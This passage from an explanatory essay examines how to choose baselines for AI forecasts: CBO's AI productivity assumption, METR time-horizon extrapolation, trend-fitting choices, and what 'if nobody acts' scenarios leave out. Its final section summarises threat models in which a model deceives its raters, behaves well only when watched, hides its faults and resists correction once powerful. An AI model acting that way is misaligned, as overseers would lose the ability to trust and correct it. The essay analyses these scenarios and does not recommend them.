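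Some of the compliance costs are not saved on any baseline. A company that paid last spring to prepare for August 2026 does not get that money back, and one that had not started will still have to pay its set-up costs before the new date. Companies avoid only the running costs for the 16 months.

The amendment also changed the current-law baseline, so an analyst estimating the effect of a further delay should now start from December 2027. One postponement is weak evidence that another will follow, and it is too early to treat the AI Act like British fuel duty. If the EU moved the date a second and third time, a forecast based on the legal start date would deserve much less trust.

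### The AI assumption in the US budget baseline

The level of AI capability that an analyst holds fixed is often harder to find than the laws, which are written down. CBO's February 2026 outlook is an unusually important example because so many budget estimates start from it. Its growth forecast includes a boost from AI of 0.1 percentage points of productivity growth a year from 2026 to 2036, according to *The Congressional Budget Office’s Updated Projections* (2026), published by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. Gaudette and Moller (2026), in *How Will AI Impact the Federal Budget?*, specify that this means total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and equipment. They were still using the February figure in June.

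Over ten years the boost adds up to about 1%. *Trump’s immigration curbs will help take 2.4 million people out of the workforce* (Bove, 2026) also reports that output in 2036 will be 1% higher than it would have been without AI.

Quartz's *Trump's tariffs amount to self-inflicted blows that will drag down the economy* quotes CBO as expecting gains from widespread adoption of "the generative AI applications currently in production". CBO adds that the effects are gradual because businesses usually take years to integrate new technology into their work. Taken literally, this wording assumes that AI products stay roughly as they were when CBO completed its economic forecast in December 2025, while their use spreads. That assumption is defensible for an agency that does not want its budget projections to depend on technology that does not exist yet. But it describes the industry poorly, because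 AI companies replace their main products within months. CBO's figure is therefore better understood as an estimate for existing AI than as a prediction about AI in general.

The comparison with a world "without AI" also relies on a second baseline, the usual trend in productivity growth, which already includes a steady supply of new technology. CBO allows that AI might speed up innovation or might only keep it going at the pace of the past two decades. In the second case, AI would add nothing to the trend, even if growth would have slowed badly without it. The 0.1 points are an addition to what CBO would otherwise have forecast, and may not equal AI's full contribution to the economy.

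Some economists think the evidence does not yet support even this small boost. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research centre in Washington, argues this in *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*. US labour productivity, or output per hour worked, grew by about 1.3% a year from 2013 to 2019 and has grown by 2.4% a year since 2022. Optimists credit AI with part of the increase. CSIS finds that companies were mostly shedding workers they had held on to in 2020 and 2021, and that none of six measures of an industry's exposure to AI predicts where hours fell. However, its industry productivity figures stop in 2024, so they provide little evidence about the effects of later, much stronger models.

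Economists at the Federal Reserve reached a similar view in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), which was mostly completed in June 2026. They find that AI's effect on total productivity still appears small and that most companies use it lightly or not at all. This supports a cautious estimate of AI's effect so far. It could support either a low or a high estimate for the next ten years, since light use today leaves plenty of room for growth.

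The consequences for the budget are large. CSIS cites a CBO rule of thumb that a lasting change of 0.1 percentage points in productivity growth moves deficits by about $300 billion over ten years. At the other extreme, Harris, Mehrotra and Overcash (2026), in *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?*, model a once-in-a-generation productivity boom, which could shrink annual deficits from roughly 6% of GDP to 2%. Once they add effects particular to AI, such as longer lives that raise pension costs and a shift of income from wages to more lightly taxed profits, more than half of that improvement could disappear. Growth forecasts by economists and AI experts vary widely, so a budget analyst who adopts CBO's baseline unchanged has taken a position on AI, perhaps without noticing.

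### No change as a test for forecasters

Serious forecasters sometimes assume that current conditions will hold, even though that assumption fails quickly, partly because a forecast of no change is often very hard to beat.

The classic demonstration comes from exchange rates. In *Empirical Exchange Rate Models of the Seventies* (1983), the economists Richard Meese and Kenneth Rogoff tested the leading models of the time, which explained currency values by money supplies, interest rates, national output and trade. They used the models to forecast the dollar's rate against the German mark, the Japanese yen, the British pound and an average of several currencies. For each month in the test, they fitted the models to earlier data and forecast rates from one month to a year ahead. They then compared the errors with those of a forecast that the rate would not change.

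None of the exchange-rate models reliably beat a forecast of no change, even though Meese and Rogoff gave several of them the actual later values of variables such as interest rates, which a real forecaster would have had to predict.

Exchange rates often moved sharply in those years. The no-change forecast did well because the models could not predict which way the rate would go next. If a pound costs $2.00 today, a model predicts $2.20 and the price turns out to be $2.05, the model misses by 15 cents and the no-change forecast by 5. The success of the no-change forecast was a reason to distrust the models, but it did not show that exchange rates were stable.

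The same test can be applied to any method for predicting AI's effects. Suppose a consultant predicts that a new law will reduce AI-assisted fraud by 30% next year. Before relying on that, a minister could check whether the consultant's earlier predictions were more accurate than simply repeating the previous year's figure. If repeating the figure was more accurate, the minister does not yet have a good reason to pay for the consultant's more elaborate method.

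A no-change forecast is much too easy to beat for anything that grows steadily. If the number of people using an AI product doubles every year, a no-change forecast gives half the true figure after one year and a quarter after two. Almost any forecast of growth will be closer, even a careless one. A baseline that holds the growth rate constant is harder to beat, and it also assumes the status quo, although it produces a rising curve.

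### When a frozen baseline works and when it has gone stale

A frozen baseline works best over short periods and for things that change slowly or unpredictably. It takes little work to build, and other people can reproduce it without sharing the analyst's opinions about the future. It also gives every proposal the same starting point. If CBO changed its view of future tax policy between two bills, legislators could not tell whether a difference in estimated cost came from the bills or from the change in baseline.

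Those advantages last only while the frozen list roughly matches the world. CBO's February 2026 baseline diverged from reality within months, in ways worth checking for in other baselines.

Something that a status quo baseline holds fixed can change outright. CBO projected that higher tariffs, including their wider economic effects, would reduce deficits by $3.0 trillion through 2035, assuming that trade policy stayed as it was in November 2025. By September 2026, Econbrowser's *The Cyclically Adjusted Budget Balance* (2026) described the tariffs that the president had imposed under emergency powers as illegal and supposed to be fully refunded, while newly announced tariffs faced their own challenges. A month earlier, Lichtenberg (2026), in *Trump’s $200 billion tariff hit swells budget deficit to $2.1 trillion*, had reported that CBO's figure for the 2026 deficit was up from $1.9 trillion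 in February to $2.1 trillion. The baseline had described policy fairly on its cut-off date, but by August it was a bad guide to the year's borrowing.

New evidence can also make an estimate in the baseline outdated while the policy stays the same. CBO had estimated that foreign exporters were absorbing about 5% of the cost of the tariffs. In *Answers to Questions for the Record* (2026), written for two senators in May, CBO cited newer evidence that the share might have reached 10 to 15% by the end of 2025. Americans still bore most of the cost, so this was a reason to update the estimate but keep the analysis.

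Events missing from the original list of assumptions are harder to catch. In the same answers, CBO said it had not completed an analysis of the economic effects of the conflict with Iran, which began after the February outlook. Checking the original assumptions one by one would not have revealed the problem, because none of them concerned a war. Repeated errors in the same direction, as with fuel duty, are another sign of a faulty assumption and can appear even when nobody has identified it.

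For AI, the first thing to check is whether the models in the baseline are still the ones people use. Suppose a company assesses the risk of cyberattacks in January, holding the capability of its best model fixed, and in June releases a model that can break into systems the January model could not. The company can still use the January assessment to measure how much the risk has grown, but not to predict what would happen if it removed a safeguard in June, because the safeguard now applies to a more capable model than the one it assessed.

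## Extending a trend: what to measure, over what period, and with what curve

In autumn 2026 the United States had about 700,000 fewer white-collar jobs than in April 2023, and 1.5 million fewer than it would have had if white-collar employment had followed its 2005–2019 trend. Both figures come from a study by the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, and its partner RAISE US, as reported in *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026).

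The first figure compares the present with a level held constant, and the second compares it with an extended trend. A bookkeeper whose job disappeared counts as missing in both. A graduate whom a bank would have hired in an ordinary year counts only in the second. The researchers think most of the missing workers, like the graduate, were never hired.

The second figure depends heavily on which years set the trend. In *Three Million Missing Jobs*, from earlier in 2026, the institute's chief economist, Levanon, counted twice as many missing jobs against a pre-pandemic trend. White-collar industries added 569,000 jobs a year from 2010 to 2019, according to Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026). At that pace, they would have gained 2 million jobs in the three and a half years after April 2023. They lost 700,000 instead, leaving a gap of 2.7 million.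 A trend that starts in 2005 also includes the 2008 recession, so it probably rises more slowly and leaves a smaller gap. The two counts may also cover different industries.

None of these numbers is an estimate of AI's effect. The researchers name higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom as other possible causes. Levanon finds that employment had roughly returned to its old trend by late 2022 and then fell below it. ChatGPT came out that November, during the steepest rise in US interest rates in decades, so the timing alone can't separate the effect of AI from that of higher rates.

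Anyone who extends a trend has to choose a data series, a period to fit, a curve and a point at which to stop. These choices matter even more for AI than for office jobs because AI's measured abilities grow much faster.

### Where METR's trend leads

The best-known trend in AI comes from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a Californian non-profit organisation that tests AI models. It measures a model's time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that the model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method:

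1. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt each task and times them. The task's length is the geometric mean of their successful times, a kind of average that gives less weight to very slow attempts.
2. The AI model attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a curve relating the model's chance of success, *p*, to the task's length in human time, *t*.
4. The time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

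Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write the curve as

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = α − β log₂ *t*

where α is higher for more capable models and β shows how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. At *p* = 50% the left side is zero, so the time horizon is 2^(α/β).

In November 2026 Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the best public models at up to 27 hours and the doubling time at about 3.6 months. When METR first published the trend in March 2025, it reported a doubling time of seven months. With *d* for the doubling time in months, the horizon *m* months later is

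27 × 2^(*m*/*d*) hours

| Doubling time | November 2026 | November 2027 | November 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 27 hours | 270 hours | 2,700 hours |
| 7 months | 27 hours | 90 hours | 290 hours |

At 40 hours a week, 290 hours is about seven weeks of work and 2,700 hours is well over a year. An employer planning for 2028 would prepare very differently for the outcomes in the two rows, although both rows start from the same 27 hours and use doubling times that METR published.

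An error in the starting point matters much less. In a January note, METR (2026) put the usual error bars at about a factor of two in each direction, and wider for the newest models. If the true starting point were 13.5 hours, every number in the first row would halve, and the trend would reach each level 3.6 months later. An error in the doubling time compounds. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The horizons moved by as much as a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time never moved by more than 10%. Even so, a 10% change in either direction from a doubling time of 3.6 months would put the 2028 figure anywhere from about 1,800 to 4,600 hours.

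The 27 hours describes the difficulty of the task, not how long an AI system can work alone, as people often assume. AI systems are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A model also doesn't have an even chance on every task of that length. GPT-5, with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks near that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR also compares the models with somebody new to the project, such as a freelancer, who would need longer than an experienced employee.

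### What to measure

METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and most have answers that a computer can check. When METR applied its method to other kinds of work, it found similar time horizons for mathematics but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve looking at a screen and clicking.

If the shorter horizon doubles just as fast, choosing the wrong series only gets the date wrong. A horizon 50 times shorter is between five and six doublings behind, which is about 20 months if it doubles every 3.6 months and more than three years if it doubles every seven. METR has found similar growth across several fields, which supports the assumption that both horizons double at the same rate.

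But the growth rates may differ too. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares time horizons estimated from benchmarks with data that OpenAI and Google published about AI on their own staff's work. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based estimate is 33 times the horizon inside OpenAI and 41 times the one inside Google. OpenAI's internal figure also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend implies. Four months is a short period, but anyone forecasting AI's effect on office work should want data like these.

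Judgement is harder still to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful. A forecaster who wants to know when AI will take over AI research needs more than a chart of programming tasks.

One response is to combine many tests. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, merges many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In its newsletter of 11 November 2026, Epoch gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a record 174, five points above the previous best and higher than the earlier trend implied. Epoch had found in September that the top score was rising by about 14 points a year. Extending that pace from 174 gives 188 in November 2027, but it is hard to say what a model with a score of 188 could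 do. Nguyen and Fithian describe this as the drawback of combining so many benchmarks, because the index has no outside unit such as hours.

A high score doesn't guarantee useful work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch's work. None of the models, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

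Epoch's index has risen in roughly a straight line while METR's time horizon, measured in hours, has grown exponentially. These trends are compatible because METR's formula sets the horizon at 2^(α/β), so if ability α rises by the same amount every month, the horizon doubles at regular intervals. Whether progress looks steady or explosive therefore depends partly on the unit. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI capability has a scale on which every step is the same amount of improvement. This is a good reason to distrust the claim that "AI is improving exponentially" when no measure is given, but it is a weaker objection to a forecast stated in hours on named tasks, because people can check whether the forecast came true.

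### Why old and new scores don't join up

As models improve, they complete nearly all of a test's tasks, and their scores no longer show which model is better. METR warned that its previous task set gave unreliable results above 16 hours, and the November 2026 update added much longer tasks. The 27-hour result comes from that harder set.

It is tempting to draw a line from METR's figure of about one hour in March 2025 to the 27 hours of November 2026. That would give a doubling time of 4.2 months, but the line would run between different sets of tasks. Here is how such a line can mislead, with invented numbers:

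| | Old tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| January's model | 10 hours | 15 hours |
| July's model | Not tested | 30 hours |

A line from the first score to the last shows the horizon tripling in six months, a doubling time of 3.8 months. On the new tasks alone, it doubled in six months. The extra growth came from the change of tasks, perhaps because the new ones were slightly easier for AI than others of the same length.

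The remedy is to run the same models on both sets of tasks. When METR changed its tasks in January 2026, it re-estimated the horizons of 14 of 33 models (METR, 2026). It left out the others partly because some were no longer publicly available and the oldest would have needed large changes to the software that runs the test. The new estimates for individual models mostly fell within the old error bars. Even so, METR's estimate of the pace of progress became much higher, according to the online essay *METR Time Horizons*. Estimates that each stay within their error bars can still shift enough together to change the slope of a trend.

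Even with a fixed set of tasks, task length is an uneven measure of AI progress. Nguyen and Fithian examined 228 METR tasks and found that AI systems have almost as much trouble with two-minute tasks as with half-hour ones. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. METR had no valid human timings for 29% of the tasks, so it used an expert's estimate of their length. These estimates are more common for longer tasks, so they matter most for the newest models.

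### Which years to fit

The doubling time of METR's series has depended on the starting date. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, August 2025) put it at about 210 days over the long run, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. At those rates, a horizon of 27 hours would grow in a year to roughly 90, 110 and 180 hours respectively, and at the newer doubling time of 3.6 months it would grow to roughly 270.

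A long period includes more models, so one unusual release can't change the slope of the trend line much, but it also mixes years in which companies built AI in different ways. A short period reflects current methods but may include only a few leading models, and an analyst who tries enough starting dates can find almost any slope.

Cotra (2026) describes facing this choice in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. In January 2026, extending the long-run trend gave a horizon of a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. She suspected that the recent pace was faster and guessed 24 hours. By early March, a new model had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66, and she already considered her guess much too low. With an interval that wide, the new model alone could hardly settle which trend was right.

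A causal explanation is better evidence that a trend has entered a new period than a bend in the chart. A plausible explanation for AI is that companies have greatly expanded reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives a reward for success. This is easiest to do where a computer can check the answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds faster progress on three measures, concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warns that the speed-up may not extend to work that is harder to check. Recent years are therefore a sensible basis for projecting programming ability, but a poor one for projecting, say, how well AI will manage staff.

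The same explanation suggests that the faster pace may be temporary. *METR Time Horizons* predicts a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of computing budgets. A company that devotes 1% of its computing power to reinforcement learning can increase that share tenfold only twice before it reaches the whole budget. After that, the computing power used for reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as the budget itself. METR's latest doubling time shows no such slowdown yet.

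### Which curve to draw

Several curves can fit the same past data but give different forecasts. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* fits four curves to METR's results up to early 2026 and finds that they fit about equally well. The table gives the average date at which each curve reaches each of two time horizons. Some forecasters associate the longer one, 125 years of human work, with the full automation of programming.

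| Curve | One-month horizon | 125-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Steady exponential | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Accelerating (quadratic) | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| Accelerating (power law) | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| S-curve with a ceiling | Almost never | Almost never |

Someone familiar with METR's data replied that most of the alternative curves would fit badly if the analysis went back to 2019. The essay's author then added the older models and found that the curves still fitted about equally well.

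New data can change these dates as much as a different curve can. Even the steady exponential reaches a month of work, about 167 hours, in September 2027 if it starts from 27 hours and doubles every 3.6 months. That is a year earlier than the date in the table, although part of the change may come from METR's new tasks.

METR itself uses the steady exponential. It found that a straight line and a curve that accelerates towards infinity both fitted its first six years of data worse. It doesn't fit an S-curve because it has seen no sign of growth slowing down, and because the early part of an S-curve looks just like an exponential. An invented ceiling of 1,000 hours shows how close they can be:

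| Curve | One year ago | Now | In one year | In two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, tenfold a year | 2.7 hours | 27 hours | 270 hours | 2,700 hours |
| S-curve with a 1,000-hour ceiling | 2.8 hours | 27 hours | 220 hours | 740 hours |

With error bars of a factor of two, nobody could tell 2.7 hours from 2.8. The absence of a slowdown therefore rules out a ceiling that is already close, but it is almost no evidence about one a few doublings away. Anyone who draws a ceiling needs a reason from outside the data for its height.

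Economists have the same difficulty with far longer records. Income per person in the United States has grown by roughly 2% a year since the late nineteenth century, so 2% is the usual baseline for future growth. But over thousands of years, growth in total world output has accelerated. *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 2000) describes three eras of steady growth, based on hunting, farming and industry, each roughly a hundred times faster than the one before. Hanson thinks the pattern weakly suggests that another era could begin within a century, with an economy that doubles in days. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020) fits one continuously accelerating curve to 12,000 years of output, and the curve's central projection becomes infinite around 2047.

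A simple accelerating rule shows where the infinity comes from. Let an economy of size 100 grow by 2% a year at first, and let its growth rate double whenever its size doubles:

| Years from now | Steady 2% growth | Accelerating growth |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 164 | 200 |
| 40 | 221 | 500 |
| 49 | 264 | 5,000 |
| 50 | 269 | Infinite |

No economy can become infinite, so Roodman treats his equation's prediction of an infinite one as a sign that the equation leaves something out. The equation also predicts faster growth in recent decades than the world has had. The usual explanation for the old acceleration is a feedback loop in which more people had more ideas, which led to more food, which supported more people. The loop weakened when richer families began having fewer children.

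Steady growth of about 2% a year is the better baseline for a finance ministry's ten-year plan, because it described rich countries well through electricity, cars and computers. But it assumes that nothing will replace the broken feedback loop in which economic growth supported more people, who then produced more ideas. AI that does research could replace it, since a richer economy can build more computers much faster than it can raise more scientists. Somebody who uses 2% as the baseline in an argument about whether AI will transform growth has therefore assumed part of the answer.

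### Using past technologies when there is no trend yet

AI's effect on the whole economy has no long record to extend, so economists have to build an estimate from parts. Daron Acemoglu (2024), in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, and Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, multiply the same four quantities to estimate the gain in total factor productivity. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* sets their inputs side by side:

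| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy's tasks that AI could affect | 20% | 60% |
| Share of those that are profitable to automate | 23% | 50% |
| Average cost saving | 27% | 40% |
| Labour's share of the value produced | 53.5% | 57% |
| Productivity gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% |

Aghion and Bunel's estimate of a 0.68 percentage point boost a year is about ten times Acemoglu's 0.07. No single input differs by more than a factor of three, but the differences multiply. CBO's estimate of 0.1 is close to Acemoglu's.

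Acemoglu's inputs now look too low, though a high input needs evidence too. He took the 23% from a study of computer vision that predates current models, and what is profitable to automate changes as AI becomes cheaper and better. In 2026, Anton Korinek and colleagues published three scenarios rather than choosing a single value, with gains of 0.7%, 3.1% and 13.4% over six years. The lowest is about as large as Acemoglu's ten-year figure, and the highest is twice Aghion and Bunel's.

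Aghion and Bunel also use past technologies to estimate AI's effect on productivity growth. If AI raises growth as much as electricity did in the 1920s, the gain would be about 1.3 percentage points a year, and if it resembles the computer boom of the late 1990s, about 0.8 points. The comparison captures things that a list of tasks misses, such as new products and reorganised factories. But it uses each technology's best years. Factories had been installing electric motors for decades before the 1920s with much smaller productivity gains, and the computer boom faded in the mid-2000s. An analyst who uses a past technology as a guide should include its slow years as well, or explain why AI won't have them.

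### When policies and incentives change

Governments and companies helped to produce every trend in this field, and they may change course. The economist Robert Lucas made a general argument of this kind, now called the Lucas critique, in his 1976 paper *Econometric Policy Evaluation*. Economists had been using estimates of how people responded to past policies to predict the effects of new ones. Lucas objected that people would notice the new policy and behave differently, so the old estimates would no longer hold.

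The standard example is the relationship between inflation and unemployment. In the 1950s and 1960s, unemployment tended to be lower in years when prices rose faster, and some economists concluded that a government could raise employment by accepting higher inflation. In the 1970s, workers and firms came to expect the inflation and built it into wages and prices. Many countries then had high inflation and high unemployment at the same time.

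Suppose a law halved the growth of the computing power available for AI. If computing power has been responsible for half of AI progress, then by a simple calculation progress would slow by a quarter and METR's doubling time would lengthen from 3.6 months to 4.8. But the law would also give companies a stronger reason to look for methods that need less computing power. Carollo and colleagues cite an estimate that such improvements already make models three times more efficient each year. Progress might then slow by less than a quarter. Alternatively, investors might lose interest in a capped industry, and progress could slow by more. The old trend is still a reasonable baseline for a world without the law, but it isn't enough to predict progress with the law in place.

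The critique also applies to changes that governments don't make. Once investors watch a benchmark, companies have a reason to train their models for tasks like those in it, and scores can rise faster than usefulness. If AI does more of the research itself, the process behind the trend also changes. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that METR has already estimated that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as it used to.

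### Why trust an AI trend at all?

Lucas gave economists a reason to expect trends to break, but no way of telling when. METR's time horizons have grown exponentially since 2019, even though companies changed how they build AI several times. Each time the pace of growth changed, it got faster. Anyone who refused to extend the trend during those years because the current methods would run out would have been wrong about the trend, even though they were right that the methods would run out.

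The trend may be steady because it adds up the work of many competing teams. When one approach stalls, money and researchers move to another, so the total changes less than any of its parts. Forecasters can extend the trend without predicting which techniques will work, as they would have to if they reasoned from individual techniques. This makes the trend a useful check on anyone with a strong opinion about a particular technique.

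The trend has also survived reanalysis. Nguyen and Fithian, who criticise METR's estimates in detail, don't dispute the exponential growth. The essay that fitted four curves used a different statistical method and found a doubling time of 4.3 months, close to METR's estimate at the time. All these checks used METR's tasks, though, so they are better evidence that METR's calculations are right than that its tasks represent real work.

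### Where to stop

No exponential trend can continue forever in a finite world, and the first limit it reaches may well be money. If a training run costs $1 billion today and the cost triples every year (both invented figures), a run in ten years will cost $59 trillion, nearly twice what the United States now produces in a year. A trend that depends on spending growing this fast has to slow well before then, unless AI enlarges the economy enough to pay for it.

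Physical supply may limit growth sooner. Carollo and colleagues find that demand for some goods that data centres need has exceeded the capacity to produce them. Prices of memory chips and other inputs have risen enough to increase overall US inflation. Such shortages usually delay growth instead of ending it, because high prices encourage manufacturers to build more factories. But factories take years to build, while METR's 3.6-month doubling time implies a tenfold increase every year.

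The series can also end while AI keeps improving, because measurement becomes too expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost more than $1 million. On the faster trend, METR would need tasks of about 270 hours by November 2027. Timing 50 of those in the same way would take 27,000 hours. Each attempt would take nearly seven weeks, and the horizon would have grown by another third by the time the results were in.

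A single trend line through METR's series probably doesn't deserve much weight more than a year ahead. A baseline for November 2027 could then be a 50% time horizon of 90 to 270 hours on software tasks with checkable answers. This assumes exponential growth at a pace between METR's first and latest estimates, and no new law or shortage that changes the pace. By 2028, the projections from those two rates differ by a factor of more than nine, and the higher one is for tasks that take longer than a working year, which METR has never timed anyone doing.

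## Removing the interventions: what happens if nobody acts

An extended trend keeps today's protective work in place, whereas a no-intervention counterfactual removes some of it. People who ask what happens "if nobody acts" usually have such a counterfactual in mind, but they rarely say whose actions it leaves out.

### Whose actions to take out

Arguments about AI commonly remove one of four things:

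- **New laws.** Companies go on doing what they do now, and governments add nothing.
- **Work by people who fear a catastrophe.** The researchers and donors who came to the field because AI might kill or overpower humanity stop, and everyone else carries on.
- **All safety work at AI companies.** Nobody tests a model for dangerous abilities or trains it to refuse harmful requests.
- **All public reaction.** Accidents happen, and no voter, customer, court or journalist does anything about them.

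A world without safety work at AI companies is hard to imagine because much of that work also improves the product. For example, Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the answers they prefer. The technique helped turn programs that only continued a text into chatbots that people would pay for. An analyst who removes safety work from the baseline therefore has to decide whether to remove those chatbots as well.

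The analyst also has to decide whether the people who remain would respond to the removal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that worried researchers catch 10 serious faults a year, and that without them other engineers would catch 6 of those a little later. Removing the researchers leaves 4 faults a year uncaught if the analyst lets the engineers respond, and 10 if the analyst holds the engineers' behaviour fixed.

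### The optimists of 2019

In August 2019 the research project AI Impacts interviewed Rohin Shah, then a PhD student at Berkeley, for *Conversation with Rohin Shah*. His "extremely rough" guess was a 90% chance that advanced AI would not cause human extinction by acting against people, even if current longtermists did not intervene further. Longtermists, who give great weight to the distant future, supplied much of the money and staff for research on AI catastrophe at the time.

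Shah removed only their future work. He kept AI companies and the rest of the research field, and his main reason for optimism depended on them. He expected AI to improve gradually, so that systems would fail in small ways before they could fail in fatal ones, and he expected researchers to correct the causes instead of patching the symptoms. As evidence, he cited the large amount of fairness research that followed the discovery that AI systems could be unfair. He also thought companies would be careful because extinction would be as bad for them as for everyone else. His 90% estimate is therefore for a world in which many people still act, for ordinary reasons. The other 10% is not the whole risk from AI, since he considered only systems that pursue goals of their own and not, for example, people who use AI to make weapons.

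The 10% estimate depends heavily on progress being gradual. In his Alignment Newsletter, Shah recalled putting the chance of doom at 70% if AI improved in a sudden jump, though with far less confidence than his other numbers. If both figures refer to the same harm, he must have thought a jump less than about 14% likely, because 70% of 14% is already about 10%.

AI Impacts also interviewed Christiano, Adam Gleave, Robin Hanson and Ernest Davis. Bergal (2020), in *Takeaways from safety by default interviews*, found that the optimism often came from the same two beliefs, that AI would develop gradually and that people would fix problems as they found them. Bergal was struck by how few of the arguments were technical. Whether engineers repair a broken system or hack around the fault is a question about institutions, which economists or sociologists may be better placed to answer than safety researchers.

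Not all the interviewees trusted those institutions. Gleave expected AI researchers to solve the safety problems eventually, but he complained that the field preferred flashy results to careful engineering, and he thought some other engineering disciplines were more likely to get reliability right by default. A reader of Shah's newsletter described machine learning as a culture of trying random fixes until something appears to work. Researchers at MIRI, the institute whose leaders put the chance of extinction above 90%, expected trial and error to produce only fixes that appear to work. Much of the disagreement is about whether a fix that stops the visible failures also removes their cause.

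Hanson thought human-level AI was probably centuries away and that a hundred people were enough to watch the problem for the time being. His timeline now looks much too long. He also argued that safety work becomes much more effective once there are concrete designs to study. There are now plenty of them, so his argument supports doing far more work than he recommended.

Christiano estimated that AI reduced the expected value of the future by about 10%, and that a concerted effort by longtermists could halve the loss. Expected value weights each possible future by how good it would be, so his figure wasn't simply the probability of disaster. One of the newsletter's readers illustrated the difference with a person falling from a 90-storey building. The person will almost certainly die, but nearly all the value left in their future lies in the unlikely cases where a net catches them. Christiano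 argued for a low number partly in this way, reasoning that few things can each destroy a tenth of the future's value, or there would be no value left. That reasoning may be a good guide to which futures are worth planning for, but it is weak evidence about which are likely.

Anyone who quotes Shah's 90% today should consider how the longtermists have changed since 2019, when they were a fairly small research community. Shah has since worked on safety at Google DeepMind, and Christiano has joined OpenAI's board. Removing everyone who entered the field because they feared a catastrophe would now take away a good part of the AI companies' own safety teams, a much larger removal than Shah had in mind.

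### How much protection the pessimists leave in

In 2022 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued that the easiest path to very powerful AI probably ends in an AI takeover "without specific countermeasures". Her companies are in a race, but they do make an effort. They train their models on human feedback and correct everyday misbehaviour. The danger arises in steps:

1. People reward the answers that look good to them.
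2. A capable model learns that deceiving its raters sometimes earns more reward than honesty.
3. The same model understands that it is in training, so it behaves well wherever people can check.
4. Once it is powerful enough to stop people from correcting it, it no longer has a reason to behave well.

Cotra removed only the countermeasures aimed at this sequence, such as ways of detecting a model that behaves well just because people are watching. Her conclusion is a forecast of what happens if developers lack those countermeasures, not her estimate of what will happen. She has since admitted that AI is improving faster than she guessed, which makes the condition more worrying because developers have less time to invent the countermeasures.

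In early 2023 Holden Karnofsky, who was also at Open Philanthropy then and later joined Anthropic, described a similar default scenario, in which people pay little attention to the possibility of AI with dangerous goals of its own. In his story, companies retrain their models until the faults stop appearing and take the falling number of incidents as proof of success, when the models may only have become better at hiding them.

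Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI removed even fewer interventions in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their claim applies only if somebody builds superintelligence with anything like current methods and understanding. Company safety teams, regulators and worried researchers can stay in the scenario because Yudkowsky and Soares think they would fail, so the only intervention missing is a halt. MIRI has since drafted an international agreement, Plan S. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) name it as one of two policies that could follow a temporary slowdown.

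The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2025 that AI is a "normal technology", like electricity or the internet. They expected its effects to take decades, because organisations change slowly and existing rules already restrict what software may do in dangerous work. Their default scenario includes the protection that courts, regulators and cautious purchasing departments provide. It leaves out emergency measures such as limits on who may build powerful AI. They thought such measures could make society more fragile. In June 2026 their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, still described AI as transformative but "not superintelligence".

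Narayanan and Kapoor offered "normal technology" as a description, a prediction and a recommendation. This makes it awkward as a baseline, because the prediction may come true only if people follow the recommendation. The evidence since then is mixed. Most companies still use AI lightly, as Narayanan and Kapoor expected. But slow adoption elsewhere offers little protection when AI companies are the first to use their own products. METR's estimate that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as it used to suggests that AI developers adopt those products very quickly.

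| Position | Taken out | Left in place |
|---|---|---|
| Shah, 2019 | Further work by longtermists | Companies and other researchers who fix problems as they appear |
| Cotra, 2022 | Countermeasures aimed at AI takeover | Training and testing against everyday misbehaviour |
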